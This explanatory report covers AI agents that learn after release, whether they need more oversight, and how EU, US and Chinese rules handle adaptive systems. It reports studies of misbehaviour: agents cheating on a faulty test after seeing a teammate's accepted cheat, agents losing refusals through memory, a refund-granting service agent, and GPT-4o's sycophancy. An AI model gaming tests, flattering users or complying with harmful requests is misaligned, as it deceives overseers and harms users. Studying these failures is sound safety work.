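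For R1, the developers first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning. They followed this with reinforcement learning, more training on selected answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning. These are the results they reported:

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 71.0% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500, mathematics problems | 95.9% | 97.3% |
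| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 73.3% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces, competitive programming rating | 1,444 | 2,029 |

R1 was much better at programming and slightly worse at science. The extra stages included far more than the initial examples, so the table does not show how much the examples contributed. Both models also began with what they had learned in pretraining, so this is not a comparison of human knowledge with pure experience.

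DeepSeek's experiments with a smaller model are more informative about the starting point. A model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The same model scored 72.6% when the developers instead trained it to imitate R1's answers, so it learned more from another agent's experience than from its own.

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or just makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yang Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They let each model try a problem k times and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct, a measure called pass@k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were given many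 attempts.

Suppose, for example, that the original model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. After training, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Training has made the model much more useful, raising its average score with one attempt per problem from 5% to 45%. It has also narrowed what the model can do, because with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model will almost certainly solve both, and the trained one will solve only the first.

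*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, reports the opposite. After more than 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on varied tasks, a small model solved some problems that the original model had failed no matter how many attempts it got. The gains were largest where the original was weakest. Xumeng Wen and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection, that a model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. When they also required correct reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage.

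These results are compatible if short training mostly improves what a model can already do, while longer training on unfamiliar tasks can add new abilities. In either case, the model's initial knowledge matters a great deal, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, and a model with no useful knowledge would almost never solve a competition problem by chance. AlphaGo Zero could start with random weights because one side wins every game, however badly both play.

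Pretraining fits neither Sutton's position nor Marcus's very well. It gives a model an enormous amount of human knowledge, which Sutton regards as a limitation. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he predicted that systems that learn from their own experience would overtake language models. But language models acquired their knowledge by a general method that improves with computing power, as *The Bitter Lesson* recommends. Marcus can point out that the models needed a rich starting point, but it is not the kind he proposed, because nobody built in a theory of objects or causes.

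### Agents with and without accumulated memory

Memory tests measure the value of experience after release more cleanly, because researchers can give the same model the same tasks with and without its notes. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) let models keep a file of strategies and code as they worked through a series of problems, without telling them the correct answers. In one task, the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 10% of these puzzles without the file and 99% with it. It had found that a short Python program could search all the combinations, and it saved and reused that program.

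This case is extreme because one discovery solved every later puzzle, so experience was perfectly reliable and the agent had a long series of puzzles to use it on. Smaller models gained less, partly because they produced fewer good solutions to save, so what a model could learn from experience depended on what it could already do.

*Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on websites, where tasks vary more. The agent turned its successful attempts into general routines, such as how to find a place on a map by its name, and consulted them later. It completed 35.5% of the tasks in WebArena, which uses realistic copies of websites, compared with 23.5% for a similar agent without such routines. On a second set of tasks, its advantage over agents that relied on examples prepared in advance grew from 8.9 to 14.0 percentage points as the test websites became less like those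 in the examples. Russell and Norvig expect learning to help most in this situation, because the designer's preparation no longer matches the world.

Memory can make an agent perform worse when the world has changed since the notes were written. The agents in *Experience Rot* did much worse with their own outdated experience than with an invented history that included a checking step. The researchers who wrote that history needed to know only that something might change and that checking took little effort, not what the change would be.

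## Whether agents that learn need more human oversight

If an agent's own notes can make it perform worse, someone may have to keep checking what it has learned. Human oversight is people's ability to monitor, approve, correct or stop what a system does. The usual argument for giving learning agents more oversight starts from a limit on testing.

### Why test results go out of date

A test before release shows how an agent behaves under the rule it follows at the time, but an agent that learns may later change that rule. The cleaning robot whose designer wrongly guessed that square B is rarely dirty stays away from B on its first day. An inspector who tests it that day may approve it for a building where B is at the top of a staircase. After about three weeks of seeing dirt at B, the robot will start going there, and the inspector's finding, though correct on the first day, will no longer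 hold.

A locked system keeps the same rule after release, so it should handle a situation as well a year later as it did in testing, apart from any randomness in the rule. Its inspector still has to consider situations that nobody tested.

The inspector could instead have tested the robot's learning procedure, which never changes, but this works only for very small agents. An inspector could check all 15 histories that the lever agent can face in four pulls, but not the roughly 10³⁰ it could face in 100. A vacuum cleaner that reacts only to its current percept has four cases to check, however long it runs. When an agent learns, the number of cases grows the longer it runs, so a test before release can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Testing again later is easier because only one of those histories has happened by then.

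Each new test also has to be large enough to catch uncommon faults. Suppose learning has given an agent a fault that appears in 5% of cases. A test of ten cases would miss it about 60% of the time. A tester needs 59 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, or 299 if it appears in only 1% of cases. An agent that writes notes every day might need a test of that size every day, which is practical only if the tests run automatically.

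### Who is responsible for what a machine learns

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) drew a moral conclusion from the same limit on prediction. Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they can control. Normally, a machine's maker passes control to its operator by providing a manual that describes what the machine will do. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the maker is. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine that changes its own rules in use.

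In one of Matthias's examples, a group of lifts learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. The lifts leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The building's owner gave no wrong command, and the maker's algorithm worked as designed, since learning by trial and error requires making some errors. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame either the owner or the maker, and calls the result a responsibility gap.

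The natural reply is that the maker can foresee this kind of mistake without foreseeing the particular case. Lifts that experiment will sometimes leave people waiting too long, so the maker could add a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Similarly, an owner who lets a dog off the lead can be at fault even without knowing whom it will bite.

Matthias accepts in one footnote that makers might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but in another dismisses statistical foresight, because knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best guarantees nothing about a particular lift. This standard seems too high. Surgeons also know many of their risks only as statistics, and people still expect them to take precautions. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) starts from similar limits on predicting and explaining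 what learning robots do, but treats them as a factor in deciding how to assign responsibility.

In practice, people readily find someone to hold responsible. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 50 people about a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and it does so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the system's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. When a later version added a developer who had skipped security tests that could have predicted the failure, participants rated the developer's causal role about equal to the system's and rated the user's lower than before. However, the system in these stories had not learned anything after release, and a survey cannot establish whom it is fair to blame.

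Part of Matthias's argument also applies to locked systems. A neural network stores what it has learned in weights that nobody can read like a list of rules, so its maker has to infer its behaviour from tests even if the weights never change after release. Further learning makes this problem worse.

The reply to Matthias works only if makers or operators keep checking for the changes they can foresee. Matthias doubts that people can always do this, since nobody could follow 16 lifts serving 90 floors in real time. Precautions for such systems therefore have to work automatically, as the five-minute rule would.

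### Agents that became less safe with experience

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested whether agents become less safe as they learn. The agents learned by changing their weights, memory, tools or workflow (the series of steps they use to handle a task).

In one experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of software problems and wrote summaries of the strategies that had helped, with no change to its weights. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without the summaries in its input. In another experiment, a search procedure spent 20 rounds improving an agent's workflow on ordinary programming exercises. The winning workflow wrote three answers and combined them into one, which could mean choosing the most detailed answer. For a harmful request, that could also be the most harmful answer.

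| What the agent had changed | Response to harmful requests | Before | After | After, with a safety instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Its memory | Carried out the request | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Its workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Its workflow | Carried out the request | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The first agent was instructed to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, and the second was instructed to consider safety when combining answers. Neither instruction came close to restoring the original results.

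The memory comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from what the agent had learned, because other text about programming might also have made it more willing to write code. But the cause matters little to someone relying on a pre-release test, who would have expected the agent to refuse almost every harmful request.

A simulated customer service agent changed more suddenly. Shao and colleagues ran it for 100 rounds and tested it with ten requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. An owner who tested it every 50 rounds would have approved it at round 50 and not discovered the change until round 100.

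Models that trained themselves on coding tasks they created gradually became less safe over 200 training steps, even when the tasks contained nothing openly harmful. Further safety training raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its initial score.

The researchers also wrote 40 histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each history recorded which actions had earned good feedback and was followed by a request that called for a different action. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of 2025 repeated what had worked before, against the interests of the user or the business. They never did so without the history. One medical agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. The experiment shows how a bad lesson can affect an agent's behavior, but because the researchers wrote the histories, it doesn't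 measure how often agents learn such lessons.

The results on tools are less informative about learning. Agents created a tool for an ordinary task and could then reuse it for a second task where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks involved something unsafe, but agents that wrote a new tool each time might have made the same mistakes.

### Cheating after a teammate's success

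An agent can also pick up bad behaviour from other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Vaid instructed the agents not to write code just to pass that test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. In some conditions, agents could read a record of code their teammates had submitted, where an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

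Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly using one OpenAI model, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated when the record included a cheat that had been accepted, and 4% did when it included only honest work.

An inspector who tested the same model alone would have badly underestimated how often it cheats in a team. This supports the case for continued checking, although the model was locked by the usual definition, since its weights never changed. Only the text it had read was different. If reading a teammate's code counts as learning, hardly any useful language-model agent is fully locked.

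The lesson lasted for a while but did not spread easily to other agents. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In another experiment, cheating spread through networks of 256 agents on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents that worked on the second problem cheated. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would have lasting effects if they entered a shared memory or a training set.

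A built-in instruction could also cause cheating. When lone agents read that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had no teammates' work to copy. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when their instructions omitted that sentence and their record was empty.

Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. None of the runs copied or removed the cheat. How an agent responds to a bad example therefore depends partly on the model it started with, and developers can measure this before release if their tests include bad examples.

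Catching a cheat did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, a second AI model reviewed the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record, 59 cheated themselves, nearly all after seeing it marked as rejected. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would help.

### Tay and the GPT-4o update

Microsoft's chatbot Tay was an early public example of learning gone wrong. Microsoft released it in March 2016 and suspended it the next day, after it began posting offensive messages, some of them sympathetic to Nazism. The company's head of research said that Microsoft was "deeply sorry" (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

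Tay's offensive posts were only partly a result of learning. Tay was designed to learn from its conversations, but it also had a built-in function that repeated any text a user typed after "repeat after me". Walker (2016) describes how people used this function to make Tay post the most offensive things they could think of. A test before release could have found that flaw, so Tay is weak evidence that learning agents need more oversight than other agents.

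In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

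OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

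Each released version of GPT-4o had fixed weights, but the product was learning from its users through updates. Testing after each update was not enough, because the tests did not measure what had gone wrong. OpenAI limited the harm by monitoring the model in use and keeping an earlier version it could restore.

### Fixed rules, permissions and undoing mistakes

Locked systems can also fail, often without warning, because they stay the same while their surroundings change. On its first flight, in June 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket used unchanged guidance software from Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, so a number that had fit in the space the software reserved for it on Ariane 4 became too large, and the guidance system shut down. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

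A learning agent can sometimes correct this kind of mistake by itself. If the cleaning robot could not learn, it would neglect a dirty square until someone noticed, whereas the learning version starts cleaning the square after three weeks. In Matthias's similar example, a good lift system learns to keep idle lifts waiting on the 34th floor during a week-long conference there, then changes back when the visitors leave. Matthias doubts that fixed programs could handle such tasks, but also worries about who is responsible for programs that learn. Some digger wasps do eventually break off their burrow check when it keeps failing, but a machine with a fixed routine can do this only if its designer planned for it.

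Agents that learn from their teammates can pick up bad behaviour, but they can also learn to avoid it. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate's cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest teammate posted a warning, and to 2 after two warnings. An agent that ignored its teammates' posts would not have copied the cheat, but would also have missed the warnings. In a separate experiment, a warning was less effective if the system had already accepted the cheat. In that case 82% of agents cheated after the warning, compared with 20% when the record did not label the cheat.

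Supporters of equal treatment for locked and learning agents can also argue that an agent's permissions matter more than the source of its behaviour. A service agent that deals with 100 customers a day and learns to refund all of them could give away £4,000 a day if the average refund is £40. A locked agent with a programming error could do the same. Requiring approval for refunds beyond £400 a day would limit the daily loss to £400 for either agent, and the owner wouldn't need to know whether the mistake was learned. The loss would be smaller if the company could recover the money. Most agents' actions may be easier to reverse than refunds, since Anthropic judged fewer than 1% of those it sampled to be irreversible.

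This is a strong argument for limiting permissions, but learning still matters. GPT-4o and the medical agent that suggested deep breathing needed no permission except to talk. A limit on refunds works because refunds are easy to count, but a system that only checks permissions cannot easily distinguish bad advice from good. An agent that makes its own tools can also gain abilities that nobody considered when setting its permissions.

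Limits that software enforces on an agent are more dependable than limits that rely on a person reading and approving every request, because many users switch approval off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 62% of users had bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about certain commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks turned off.

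### What kind of oversight each system needs

The two arguments fit together better if oversight has both a kind and an amount. Here, "supervised" means that a person approves an agent's actions or can step in while it works:

| | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | The underwater arm that unscrewed nuts by a programmed routine. Test the routine first, and have the operator watch for conditions it was not made for. | An Argo float. Test it before launch, and monitor its data for changed conditions or faulty sensors. |
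| Learning | Claude Code in Manual mode, with saved notes. Approve its actions, read its notes, and test it again when they change substantially. | Tay. Limit what it may learn, test it automatically after changes, and keep an earlier version ready to restore. |

Both locked systems need testing before use and some way to detect changes in their surroundings. The arm's operator can see a damaged nut and take over, but the float dives unattended, so its operators have to look for unusual readings after it surfaces and may not be able to repair it.

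A user who approves each of an agent's actions still needs to check what the agent has learned. In Manual mode, a Claude Code user sees each action but may not see how notes the agent wrote last week affected it. If the agent has noted that a group of tests is unreliable, it might propose skipping them in one task after another. Each request could look reasonable, and the user would need to read the notes to find out why the tests never run.

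Designers of an unsupervised learner such as Tay need to decide in advance which parts of its behaviour experience may change. A chatbot could learn its users' interests and favourite topics while its rules against abuse stayed fixed. The fixed standard in Russell and Norvig's taxi is a similar limit. Such limits help most when learning is sudden, as it was in the service agent, because harm may occur before the next test.

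How much oversight a system needs depends on what it can do and whether people can undo the results. Matthias's lifts learn unsupervised, as Tay did, but if fixed rules control the doors and brakes, the worst result of a learned mistake is a long wait. The lifts probably need less attention than a locked program that can shut down a power station. Learning is a good reason to repeat tests and control what an agent takes in, but it does not by itself show that the agent needs more human attention overall. Developers' legal duties are a separate question.

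### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Shao and colleagues mostly ran the same safety tests on an agent before and after it learned. This can reveal harm from learning, but not whether a locked agent would have done worse when its surroundings changed. *Experience Rot* changed the surroundings, but it measured success at tasks rather than how much oversight agents needed.

A better experiment would start with identical copies of one agent. Only some would be able to learn, and each of the two groups would include copies with broad permissions and copies with narrow ones. All the copies would do the same work for several months, with the same amount of human checking, and conditions would change partway through. The researchers would record the number of serious mistakes, how long people took to notice them, and how many could be undone.

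If the learning copies did more harm at both levels of permission, even after conditions changed, that would support giving learning agents more oversight in general. If permissions explained most of the harm and the locked copies did worse after the change, oversight should depend mainly on what an agent is allowed to do. If the learning copies did more harm in stable conditions but less in changing ones, the right amount of oversight would depend on how quickly an agent's surroundings change.

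The experiment should also record how harmful changes develop. If most are gradual, regular tests will catch many of them early. If most follow a single event, as with the refund, the agent could still cause harm between tests even if they were more frequent, so people would need to control which experiences can change its behaviour.

Reports of real incidents could provide similar evidence on a larger scale if they recorded both whether an agent had changed since its last test and what it was allowed to do. Anthropic's sample of tool calls cannot provide this evidence because a single call does not show what the agent had learned beforehand.

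## How rules treat systems that keep learning after release

Lawmakers mostly use "autonomy" in the operational sense and have a separate word for learning. Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The system must also infer from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

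### Autonomy and adaptiveness in the AI Act

The Act's introductory Recital 12 explains autonomy as some independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) gives more detail. The European Commission approved the draft in February 2025 and formally adopted it in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

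The Commission counts a program as autonomous even if it waits for someone to type in data, as long as it then produces an output that nobody specified exactly. Only systems that people operate entirely by hand lack autonomy in this sense. Every AI system must have some autonomy, but adaptiveness is optional because the definition uses the word "may" for it. A locked system, which does not learn after release, can therefore be an AI system.

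By these definitions, an Argo float has plenty of autonomy and no adaptiveness. The Act probably doesn't cover it, though, because Recital 12 excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A system can escape this exclusion without learning anything from its own experience, so the test differs from Russell and Norvig's sense of autonomy. The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, even though their knowledge came from doctors, because they can reason from that knowledge to a conclusion about a particular patient.

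### Oversight, feedback loops and planned changes

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or act as safety components in certain regulated products. One example would be a recruitment agent that ranks applicants and learns from how well the people it recommended do in the job.

Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to a high-risk system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. Adaptiveness is not one of these factors, so learning affects how much oversight a system needs only if it adds to the risks. The people overseeing the agent must be able to monitor it, interpret its rankings, overrule them and stop the agent. They must also be aware that people tend to trust a machine's output too readily.

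Article 15 specifically requires developers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose the recruitment agent initially estimates that graduates of one college succeed in the job 30% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, and it recommends only people with a better than even chance of success. The company never hires anyone from that college, so the agent never gets the evidence that would correct its estimate. The cleaning robot has the same problem when it has no camera and never visits square B. The developer could have the agent recommend a few applicants at random, but the Act doesn't require a particular remedy.

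Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial. For example, the recruitment agent's provider might record that the agent will adjust how much weight it gives to work experience, within stated limits.

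*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this record must be. A provider that wrote only "the rankings will improve with use" could try to argue that it had planned for almost any change. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment, the provider also carries out the assessment without an outside body, so it can both set the limits on learning and judge whether they are good enough, though authorities can still investigate later.

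None of these duties yet applies in practice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Provision | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Definition of an AI system | 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 14 and 15, for listed uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
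| Articles 14 and 15, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 43 was not postponed, but it has little effect until there are requirements to assess systems against.

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear whether learning counts as a change of design. If it doesn't, a recruitment agent released to private companies in November 2027 could keep learning for years without having to meet the rules on feedback loops.

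### How a change control plan works

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, its system is based on evaluating a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely unchanged. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission.

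Since a law of December 2022, a manufacturer can instead get advance permission through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, covers both updates made by people and automatic updates, or "continuous learning". The procedure has five steps:

1. The manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining the software to work with a new type of scanner.
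2. It writes a protocol for making them. This covers where new data will come from, how retraining will work, what tests the new version must pass, and how the update will reach users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device and authorises the two together.
5. The manufacturer makes a planned change, tests the result and releases it if it passes. It needs no new submission as long as it keeps to the plan.

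One device with such a plan, Fibresolve, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, without an invasive procedure. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its developers updated it. They retrained the model and tested it on patients whose data they had not used in training. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom the model detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the model correctly clears). It also could not do worse than the previous version by more than a set margin for subgroups of patients.

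The overall targets stay where they were when the FDA first authorised the device, so a series of updates cannot gradually lower them. But the subgroup test compares each version only with the one before. If the margin were two percentage points, five updates could each lose two points for the same subgroup and leave it ten points worse off. A plan could prevent this by also comparing each version's subgroup results with those of the original version.

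A manufacturer often gets FDA clearance by showing that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older product has changed under a change plan, the manufacturer must compare its product with the version that existed before those changes.

Fibresolve is locked between updates, so it learns only when its developers retrain it. *AEGIS* reports that marketed medical devices with machine learning are generally locked after authorisation, and that the FDA had authorised over 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026.

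Few AI-enabled devices have predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* counts 170 devices with plans by April 2026, but this seems to include devices without AI. Of the 37 radiology devices with plans, 34 used AI, and 22 of those were cleared in 2025, so use is growing from a low base. None of the public summaries for those 34 devices describes continuous performance monitoring or states how far performance must fall to trigger retraining.

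### Forbidding change, approving its limits or monitoring it

China's medical device regulator takes the strictest approach. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, it does not allow devices to learn while in use, and it requires an algorithm to give the same results for identical inputs. Manufacturers can retrain a model on new data between releases. If retraining changes the model's performance by a statistically significant amount, the change is major and needs a new review. Manufacturers can handle minor changes themselves.

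Whether a change crosses this threshold depends on the size of the test as well as the size of the change. Suppose retraining raises a model's accuracy from 90% to 92%. With 200 test cases for each version, the difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard, but with 2,000 it would be, so the same update could count as minor or major. A fall in accuracy of the same size could also pass as minor in a small test, so the regulator needs to check that tests are large enough.

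The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been similarly cautious. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covered only models that developers train and freeze before approval, so it gave aircraft makers no guidance on how to get approval for a model that keeps learning in flight. The AI Act does not provide that guidance either, because Articles 14, 15 and 43 do not apply directly to aviation. Under the 2026 amendment, the Commission must instead take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules.

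The FDA's plans and Article 43 rely on approving limits beforehand. The AI Act also requires post-market monitoring, which a recital describes as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. Providers of high-risk systems must collect information about how their systems perform in use and report serious incidents. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template.

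The approaches differ most when a device's surroundings change. Suppose a hospital replaces its scanners, and software that reads the scans becomes less accurate:

| Approach | What can happen next | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid learning in use | The software keeps its old rule until the manufacturer releases an update, which may need review | Patients may get worse results in the meantime |
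| Approve limits beforehand | The manufacturer can update the software without a new review if its plan covers new scanners | The plan may not cover the change |
| Allow learning and monitor it | The software adapts by itself while the manufacturer tracks the results | Harm may come before anyone notices it |

Monitoring is weakest at detecting slow declines in performance. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual deterioration, because such deterioration is not a reportable event. If software that used to find 95 of every 100 tumours now finds 90, each missed tumour looks like an ordinary error. To detect the trend, somebody has to keep checking a sample of the software's results against confirmed diagnoses.

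Approving limits beforehand looks like the best of the three approaches for changes that a manufacturer can foresee and test, because it gives patients the benefit of updates without relying on anyone to notice harm afterwards. But Russell and Norvig wanted agents to learn mainly because designers cannot foresee everything, and a plan covers only what its writers foresaw. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* makes the same criticism of a proposal to add such plans to EU device law, arguing that manufacturers of innovative devices often cannot anticipate the necessary changes when they apply.

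Whether rules forbid unforeseen changes or allow and monitor them should depend on how quickly people would notice a mistake and whether they could undo it. A hospital can correct a badly learned appointment schedule within a day, but it may not discover for years that software has learned to miss early cancers.

### Agents with fixed weights and changing memory

These rules are harder to apply to language-model agents. The recruitment agent might keep notes on how past recruits turned out while running on a model whose weights never change. It could rank an applicant third in January and then, with more notes, rank an identical applicant twelfth in June.

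The Commission writes that an adapted system may give "different results from the previous system for the same inputs". Whether an agent has adapted when its notes change therefore depends on whether the notes are part of the system or part of its input. Treating them as part of the system seems better, because the Act regulates whole systems and not just the models inside them, although its definition of input data is broad enough to include the notes. The company also has the same reason to worry as if the weights had changed, since notes alone made Shao and colleagues' coding agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

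If the recruitment agent counts as a system that continues to learn, its provider must deal with feedback loops under Article 15 and can plan for learned changes under Article 43. Otherwise, the special rule on feedback loops would not apply, although the notes could create the kind of loop that rule describes.

The FDA's guidance raises a similar problem for medical agents, because it covers changes to "the AI model", which could mean only the weights. The underlying legal test is more helpful, since it depends on whether a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. China's requirement would be difficult for many language models to meet even without memory, because they usually generate text partly at random and can give two different answers to the same question on the same day.

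Who makes the change also matters. If the provider rewrites the recruitment agent's standing instructions, this is an ordinary update, and Article 43 applies if the update is substantial. If the company using the agent makes a substantial modification, Article 25 of the Act gives that company the provider's duties. When the agent writes a note itself, it is possible that nobody at either company decided on the change or read the note.

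The 2026 amendment also classifies agents separately from other learning systems. Outside bodies that assess AI must use a list of codes to state which technologies they are qualified to assess. One code is for systems that "learn from their environment", and another is for emerging technologies, including "Agentic AI". The first code excludes anything the second covers, so an agent that learns is grouped with agents that don't. An assessor qualified for agents may therefore need expertise in learning, even though the code does not list it.

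A change control plan could work for an agent's memory if it were designed for notes. For the recruitment agent, the plan might allow notes about which skills each job needs, but not about applicants' age, health or family. After every 50 new notes, the provider would test the agent on a fixed set of applications, including pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex or college. If the results crossed a set limit, the provider would restore the last approved notes. People could also read the notes and delete a single bad one. The plan would need to specify only which subjects the agent may learn about and how far its rankings may move, without predicting what it will learn about each job.
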